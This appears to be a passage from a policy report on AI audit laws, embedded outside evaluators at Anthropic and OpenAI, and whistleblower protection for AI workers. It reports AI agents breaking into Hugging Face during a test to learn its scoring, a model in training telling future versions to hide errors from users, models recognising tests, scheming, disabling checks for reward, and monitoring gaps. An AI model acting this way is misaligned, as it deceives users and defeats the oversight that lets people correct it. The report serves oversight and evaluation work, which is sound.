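The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress, would combine the two approaches. According to DLA Piper, large frontier developers would have to hire independent verification organisations that the federal government licensed and oversaw. Developers would still choose their own auditors, but an auditor that wrote false reports could presumably lose its licence and be shut out of the whole national market, which would be a much stronger deterrent than anything in the Illinois law.

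In *United States*, Tam mentions several bipartisan proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. Together, they would require independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before deployment, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems.

A federal audit law could replace the Illinois audit or add to it. If Congress expressly overrode state laws on frontier AI, the Illinois requirement would end even if the federal audit were weaker. If Congress left state laws in place, Illinois could avoid duplication by designating a federal standard as equivalent to its own law, and developers could then comply with that standard instead. Wilson Sonsini notes that California and New York have similar provisions only for incident reporting. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.

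The White House Accord would almost certainly not qualify, because it is voluntary and sets no equivalent rule for reporting incidents. A federal guidance document could qualify if it met all the conditions. A company that chose to rely on that document would break Illinois law if it failed to follow it, so a state court could enforce the federal guidance.

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI, but as of July it had not challenged the California or New York laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The firm thought Illinois's law might be more vulnerable to a challenge because of its audit requirement. Ending the requirement would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit.

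The trade groups that opposed the audit would prefer a national law. In CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming*, Megan Stokes of the CCIA argues that conflicting state rules are costly for start-ups. Her concern is reasonable for AI laws in general, but SB 315's audit applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and no other state requires one. Illinois legislators evidently see some merit in uniform rules too, since SB 315 prevents the state's cities from regulating frontier models.

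Pritzker has asked the incoming Democratic Congress to require AI risk assessments, testing and monitoring without overriding state laws. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, says strong federal regulation would be better than 50 different state laws. Supporters of audits could reconcile the two positions by asking Congress for a national minimum that lets states set stricter rules. Illinois could then keep its audit until a federal one was at least as demanding.

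## Outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check a developer's records once a year, in some cases long after the models were released. An embedded evaluator works inside the company while it is still training and using its models, with access close to an employee's. No law requires developers to accept embedded evaluators, but Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to in September 2026. By the end of November, both had signed agreements with outside groups, on very different terms.

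### What a test of the finished model misses

Outside evaluators used to work mainly on the final version of a model, shortly before release. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has also let some of them test early versions and publish their findings after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is no longer enough.

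One reason to embed evaluators is that some risks arise before a model is released. During internal deployment, a model with aims of its own could start running copies of itself without permission, or tamper with the training of the model that will replace it. Training can also produce bad behaviour that is hard to trace afterwards. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Someone who tested only the finished model might notice the hidden errors but would have little chance of learning when or why the behaviour began.

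The risk also depends heavily on safeguards outside the model. Suppose two companies use the same model internally. One records everything the model does and has staff ready to stop it at night, while the other monitors only half of the copies it runs. Tests of the model would give the same results at both companies, but the second is much more likely to miss an attack. To see the difference, an evaluator has to examine the monitoring system and talk to the people who answer its alerts.

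A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. When Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model told its testers it thought they were testing it. G4Media's *Cred că mă testați* reports that it showed this kind of awareness in about 13% of automated tests.

How much this distorts the results depends on how often the model recognises a test. If a model would misbehave in 2% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, recognising 13% of tests lowers the measured rate only to 1.7%, while recognising 90% lowers it to 0.2%. The 13% figure presumably excludes tests the model recognised without saying so. Records of real work inside the company largely avoid this distortion.

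The distortion matters most for what researchers call scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several frontier models. After limiting and then resuming internal use of one of its models, OpenAI concluded that tests before deployment were essential but that "deployment reveals behaviors they miss", according to IT Brief UK.

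Evaluators who work inside a company get better evidence, but they still have to work out how to interpret it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control over AI, says it is very hard to conclude much from test results about any setting other than the one tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, adds that results become less reliable as researchers move from testing one model to testing many agents working together, a situation she calls "a mess."

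### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Embedding outside evaluators became much easier to justify in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood investigated with OpenAI's cooperation, and all three published reports on 26 August. About 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR concluded that these agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

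METR could not have learned this by questioning a finished model. Four weeks before the reports appeared, it had published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. According to Tom's Guide, the proposal called for outsiders to read the agents' transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

Apollo argues, correctly, that a test of the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. But an embedded evaluator might not have prevented the attack either, since OpenAI's own staff were already inside the company and did not prevent it. An outsider with time to examine the test environment might have spotted a weakness in it, but this has not been shown.

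In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system it uses to monitor its agents. The exercise tested what it was like to work inside the company and began the day after OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the premises.

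The evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore could not tell whether anything had been removed. The two groups said they expected more openness in later evaluations.

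### Two pledges and a contract with Accenture

On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. He proposed embedded evaluators as a first step, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. The same day Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

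Nobody had defined the access that either pledge promised, so there was no precise way to tell whether a pledge had been broken. Six days later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

The post named Accenture, a consulting firm with about 799,000 staff, as Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture described the money more loosely, as investment in "AI safety", so it is unclear how much will pay for evaluators. Under the agreement, Accenture can also work for other developers and Anthropic can bring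 in other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although it wrote that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out the contradiction. Anthropic has at least been open about it, and waiting for a public fund to exist would have given a company a good excuse to do nothing.

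### The open letter on independence

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions. An evaluating organisation should not:

- be owned or governed by a frontier AI company;
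- have other significant commercial business with one;
- accept any payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

Accenture has trouble meeting the second condition. Tom's Guide points out that it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture can therefore afford to lose the evaluation contract. But it presumably wants its clients to keep buying Claude, and a damning report would hurt those sales.

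The letter's conditions are fairly mild. They would let a developer choose its evaluator and pay a flat fee. Under a similar arrangement, auditors in Gujarat invented readings for the factories that hired them. A stricter rule was probably impractical, because it would exclude most of the organisations able to do the work unless someone else paid for it.

METR meets the conditions more easily. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to pay for its own work at Anthropic. Donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, fund it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. David Sacks and other critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. People who know enough to evaluate frontier models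 tend to know the people who build them, so this complaint would apply to nearly any competent evaluator. Disclosing such ties seems better than disqualifying everyone who has them.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work from outside for about a year. Its 2025 review relied on internal documents that Anthropic chose to share, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a version of the company's risk report that contained five passages missing from the public version, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. This access is useful, but an evaluator who works by asking questions won't find what it doesn't think to ask about.

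Negotiations over closer access were difficult. In mid-October Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, permit timely publication and be open about redactions. The next day Anthropic announced terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that met much of this proposal. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

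Six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic, company computers, and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

The last exclusion is most likely to matter, because a model's design can affect how easily anyone can monitor it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share architectural details if there is a strong reason and the request is approved internally. The six also work apart from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work.

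Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. These terms, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes at length, correct the worst feature of the summer exercise at OpenAI.

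Anthropic has set up three levels of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest level and needs the company's approval to publish. Caution about publishing is most defensible in biology, where a careless detail could help someone build a weapon, but a right to redact such details would address that danger. A right of approval also lets the company block findings that are merely embarrassing. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

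Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest differences are that a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave, and that the examiners report to an authority with power over the bank.

### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack. It presented them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describe the four groups' tasks:

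- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will watch training runs for unwanted behaviour and help correct it.
- METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement-learning run so far. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring again, but the details were still under discussion.
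- Transluce will judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough. In 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

Transluce's second task may be the most valuable, because a company can run excellent tests and still release the model despite the results. Very few outsiders have seen how companies make that decision.

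Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work could well make models safer, but the public should not count it as a check on OpenAI.

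Apollo has published the most detail about its agreement. The table compares it with METR's at Anthropic and with the summer exercise.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Two people for three weeks | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal code and documents | Tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Code, training data, training records and unfinished models, for agreed models, periods and questions |
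| Exclusions and limits | Accompanied on site; devices stayed on the premises | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague | Employees approved by OpenAI |
| Publication | Broad summary only | No company veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
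| Redactions | Evaluators could not disclose them independently | Narrow categories; METR may criticise them | Can cover the evidence for a conclusion; Apollo may explain the effect |

### What readers would learn from Apollo

Apollo's task rests on four claims that it thinks any developer must be able to support before calling a model safe from this kind of sabotage. It uses the word "subversion" for a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment and controls, or those of its successors. The claims are that:

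1. training did not give the model an incentive to attempt subversion;
2. strong tests do not provoke it;
3. the model has not attempted it during internal use;
4. if the model reasoned about it, someone would be able to detect that reasoning.

The first question is about rewards. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. If a model gets a better score by switching off a check, it learns to switch off checks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo and OpenAI have already found that models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for as such training goes on.

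The third claim is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that something never happened. Suppose Apollo reads 30,000 randomly chosen records of internal work and finds no attempt at subversion. By a standard statistical rule, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If OpenAI's models carry out a million such tasks a month, there could still be up to 100 attempts a month. The calculation also assumes that Apollo would recognise every attempt in the records it reads. The result would apply only to the models and periods that OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo examine.

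Suppose Apollo finds that one training run repeatedly rewarded a model for evading a monitor. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data or demand redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, so Apollo can publish the conclusion. But OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, which could include the model's transcripts and the reward figures. Readers would learn that training had rewarded the behaviour, that evidence was missing, and how much Apollo thought this weakened its case. Neither they nor outside experts could check whether Apollo had read the transcripts correctly, or whether it was being alarmist or too lenient.

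An employee's account would reach the public in an even weaker form. If an engineer who is not on OpenAI's approved list told an Apollo researcher that the monitoring was off for a weekend, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before the conversation got into any substance. If Apollo did hear the story, it could publish it only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, perhaps from the monitoring records. If OpenAI wouldn't confirm it and the records were outside the agreed period, Apollo could report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it could not report that the monitoring was off.

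Office gossip can be wrong and a published error could do real damage, which is a decent reason to require confirmation. Apollo would want to corroborate such a story anyway. Involving the company in the conversation is much harder to defend. An engineer who would have spoken privately may well say nothing if a manager will hear about it, and then Apollo has no refusal to disclose.

Apollo calls its right to explain these limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement. This right should at least keep readers from taking silence about a subject to mean that Apollo found no problems, which would be the most misleading outcome. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, fear the limits could still prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

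### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Altman promised assessors employee-like access, but critics said the agreements fell short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow. Only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, she said, and none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes her asking people to imagine being an employee under those conditions. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

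OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

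Both descriptions can be accurate. Access to unfinished models and training records is far more than most outsiders have had, and METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing. But an employee isn't limited to a list of permitted colleagues and questions. On any ordinary reading, OpenAI has not yet done what Altman said it would. Mowshowitz agrees, but he welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. He notes that the company linked the agreements to the Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

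The companies' general reason for setting limits is sound. Details of a training method could be very valuable to a rival, and an evaluator who works at several developers could easily pass them from one to another, even by accident. Attackers could also steal information from evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident.

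These worries justify strict security, separate teams and redaction of technical detail. They are a much weaker reason to let OpenAI choose which employees an evaluator may hear from, because an engineer's opinion that a safety test was rushed, for example, is not a trade secret.

### Money and people

Evaluators have more money than they used to. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, a large sum for a nonprofit. At that rate, METR would raise about $142 million a year, while Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $400 million a year. If this pattern continues, developers and their business partners will pay for most of the evaluation of frontier models, and the groups with the fewest financial ties to them will do less of it.

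Pooled funding would change this, especially if an independent body assigned the evaluators, as in Gujarat. Anthropic has endorsed pooling in principle, but none of the agreements signed so far moves towards it.

Skilled people may be scarcer than money. Placing six evaluators at each of the ten or so developers that the EU's AI Office has questioned would take about 60 people who can read training records and don't work for the companies. Few such people exist, and the developers can usually pay them more. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research said it planned to open an office in Washington and to hire more people in the second half of 2026. For now METR is the only group working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about both.

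### What government testers can do

Two public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test frontier models. Neither depends on developers for income, and both can use government knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no private evaluator has.

Their work has led to fixes. The UK institute helped test OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. In 2025 CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and later found two previously unknown security flaws in the released version. OpenAI's protections at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but CAISI found a way round them that worked about half the time, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes.

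OpenAI works with both institutes under voluntary agreements. They cannot force a developer to hand over a model or open its training records, and they cannot stop a release, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access and order a model off the market. The institutes also answer to governments that want AI investment, so they may be reluctant to publish an embarrassing result. They are well placed to answer narrow technical questions, such as whether a model can help with a particular kind of attack, but finding out whether a company's staff ignored its own alarms requires someone who is there every day.

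### The first results

The most revealing result so far came from METR's work on Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, in which the company's central estimate of the speedup was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two.

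*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. At that rate, research that used to take a year takes 6.1 months, compared with 6 months at a factor of two. Anthropic's public statement was therefore consistent with the indicator but gave a poor idea of it, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

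Without private access, nobody outside the company could have made that correction, and Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing the number. But Brinsa objects that the public got the verdict without most of the evidence. Readers still have to trust METR's arithmetic, as they previously had to trust Anthropic's wording, though this is an improvement because METR has less reason to slant the answer.

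OpenAI's programme has further to go. Apollo has not said when its four months begin, so its full findings are unlikely before spring 2027.

Neither company has described an agreement that obliges it to act on a bad finding. If METR reported that Anthropic was using a dangerous model with poor safeguards, Anthropic could carry on as before. It could also decline to renew the arrangement. METR's report can lead only to bad publicity, not to a regulator's order as a bank examiner's report can.

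Existing law could supply some of what is missing. If Anthropic wrote METR's terms into its safety framework, California could penalise the company for breaking them. EU rules may be stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code of Practice, so their Model Reports must include any available reports from external evaluators. At least for a model on sale in Europe, the AI Office could then ask OpenAI for the evidence missing from Apollo's public reports and order changes if it agreed with Apollo.

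## Whistleblower laws for AI workers

Embedded evaluators depend partly on what a company's staff will tell them. Staff can also go to the authorities, but United States law protects them mainly when they report something illegal, and many of the dangers that worry AI workers don't involve breaking the law.

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the danger is lawful, but it applies only to government employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that private-sector workers have a patchwork of laws tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws protect only reports of legal violations. They name New York as the exception, but Illinois's general whistleblower law has also covered substantial and specific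 dangers to public health or safety since January 2025.

Suppose an engineer had noticed in June 2026 that OpenAI's agents could break out of their test environment, and warned a federal agency. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether federal law would have protected that engineer from being fired. California's SB 53 would have helped an engineer who worked on safety risks much more than one who maintained servers.

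### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Companies can use contracts to silence people without dismissing them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk.

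After the news site Vox published the terms, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. The press coverage led the company to release most former employees from the promise, without action by a court or regulator. If Altman was right that nobody had lost any equity, the threat had worked without being carried out, so a law that only punished retaliation might have come too late. An effective law would also have to ban such terms.

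In July 2024 other whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get permission before giving information to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. An SEC rule already bans agreements that obstruct reports to the agency about possible breaches of securities law, but it doesn't cover reports about other matters.

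Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not use contracts to prevent criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
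3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Even with these limits, the fourth principle is the most demanding, and it is the one US legislators have been least willing to adopt.

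### Who and what the federal bill would protect

The main U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced in May 2025. According to Senator Chris Coons' office, AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage workers from going to the government (*Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

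The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, so an accountant would have the same protection as a safety researcher. It applies to almost any employer, so a nurse who reported a hospital's dangerous use of a diagnostic model could qualify. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the people covered more narrowly, as workers at AI companies.

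Workers would have protection for reporting either of two things:

- **An AI security vulnerability.** This is a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means.
- **An AI violation.** This is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

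A worker needs only a reasonable belief that one of these exists, so an honest and sensible mistake would not cost anyone their protection.

The words about danger close most of the legal gap, but they protect reports of a failure to respond to a danger, not reports of the danger itself. An engineer who discovers that a model can escape its test environment and tells a manager an hour later is reporting something the company has not yet had time to respond to. A court would probably protect the engineer anyway, because the opposite reading would exclude the earliest and most useful warnings, but it would be safer for Congress to mention the danger directly. The bill also omits breaches of state law, so a report that a developer had broken SB 53 would be protected only if it also revealed a danger or a security lapse.

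Workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate or act, but would not have to report to the company first. The bill does not protect reports to journalists or the public. It may not protect reports to embedded evaluators either, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, because they do not work for the company.

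The bill also gives no agency new powers to act on what it learns. The United States has no federal regulator for frontier models, and an official who receives a convincing warning about a danger that breaks no law may be able to do little more than call the company. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A whistleblower's report would be much more useful to an official with that power.

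S. 1792 would also stop employers from using contracts to remove the rights it creates or to require arbitration before a worker can seek relief. An agreement like OpenAI's could then not stop a former employee from warning Congress. Cancelling vested equity in response would probably count as discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which the bill prohibits. But the bill would not have given Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted to criticise OpenAI in public.

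### Bringing a complaint

A dismissed worker would start with the Department of Labor. The U.S. Senate borrowed the procedure from a law that protects airline workers, and it has three main stages:

1. The worker shows that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, even if it was one of several.
2. The employer has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.
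3. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, the worker can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

Under the bill, a worker must complain to the department before suing. The airline law allows 90 days for that complaint, and S. 1792 does not set a different limit. Legal 500 notes that the bill proposes a six-year period for bringing a claim, but that figure is misleading because it applies only to the lawsuit. Someone who waited a year to complain would probably have lost the right to sue.

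The burden of proof matters because employers seldom admit to retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If her objections qualified under the bill, their timing would help her show that they had contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, and it would lose if the evidence about its motives stayed unclear.

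A worker who won would get the job back with full seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. The bill does not mention equity, so the value of double pay at an AI company depends on whether equity counts as pay. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a drafting guide from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, puts the median total pay of an engineer at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Both figures are self-reported. For an engineer out of work for a year, double pay would come to about $1.1 million if equity counted. Without equity, it would be between $480,000 and $620,000, roughly what the engineer would have earned by staying in the job.

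Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let a worker recover lost equity, but they want this written into the law because the uncertainty discourages people. Doubling lost pay is also a weak deterrent when the worker can easily find another job, because an engineer who finds an equally good one within a month has lost only a month's pay.

Workers on visas may have to leave the country before they can take their case to court. The holder of an H-1B visa, the usual one for skilled technology workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave, while under the bill a worker must wait 180 days before going to court. The Department of Labor can order a temporary return to work sooner if its investigators find merit in the complaint, but this only helps a worker who is still in the country. Ganz and Koch propose letting whistleblowers with a credible case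 stay temporarily.

### Why Congress has not passed it

Much of the delay is procedural. Chuck Grassley, the bill's main sponsor, chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the Senate sent the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Twenty-two groups wrote to that committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. *S. 1792*, a page on the bill tracker Legisletter, showed no further action by June 2026, more than a year after the referral.

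That month Grassley and Coons tried to add nearly the same text to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues credit this version with extending protection to contractors, although the original bill already covered them. The amendment then stalled along with the defence bill. A vote to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, with 60 votes needed, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Democrats blocked it over military action involving Iran and overall spending levels, not over AI.

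In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Legal 500 still listed it as pending on 5 November. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, federal law gave AI workers no more protection than it had given Kokotajlo in 2024.

S. 1792 lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress includes its text in the final defence bill. The AI dispute over the defence bill has mostly concerned chip exports, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A new version of S. 1792 would have better prospects. Bernie Sanders is expected to chair the committee that has held it, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will enter the House with whistleblower protection on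 his agenda.

Congress could also protect whistleblowers as part of a broader AI bill. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a House draft that combines whistleblower protection with independent audits, but would override state laws on model development for three years. Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two authors, has since been reworking their FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, Lau and colleagues report. A broader override might remove protection that workers in California already have.

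### California, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53 has protected some AI workers since January 2026. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, a general law from 2019, has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

| | S. 1792, if passed | California's SB 53 | EU Directive, applied to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Current and former employees and contractors, in any role | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, former staff, applicants, volunteers, shareholders and people who help them |
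| What they can report | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose |
| To whom | Agencies, the Attorney General, Congress, managers | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | The employer, national authorities, the AI Office and, under conditions, the public |
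| Burden of proof | Worker shows the report contributed; employer needs clear and convincing evidence of another reason | The same | Worker shows a report and a detriment; employer must justify its action |
| Remedy | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation, legal fees | Court orders, including temporary ones, and legal fees | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |

California's definition of who has protection is the narrowest of the three. Suppose an engineer who maintains servers learns that nobody monitored an unreleased model over a weekend. The special protection does not apply, because assessing safety risks is not part of the engineer's job. If the company promised constant monitoring in its safety framework, it has broken SB 53, and California's ordinary whistleblower law protects an employee who reports a breach of any statute. If the company promised nothing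 about weekends, the engineer may have no protection, so a vague framework leaves staff with fewer things they can safely report.

The final law also leaves out contractors. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered contractors who worked on the relevant risks, along with unpaid advisers. The omission is serious because developers hire outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour. S. 1792 covers independent contractors but is less clear about the staff of a contracting firm. If a developer told a testing firm to take an outspoken employee off the project, the developer could argue that it had never employed or paid that person. Ganz and Koch recommend naming outside evaluators and their employees in the law.

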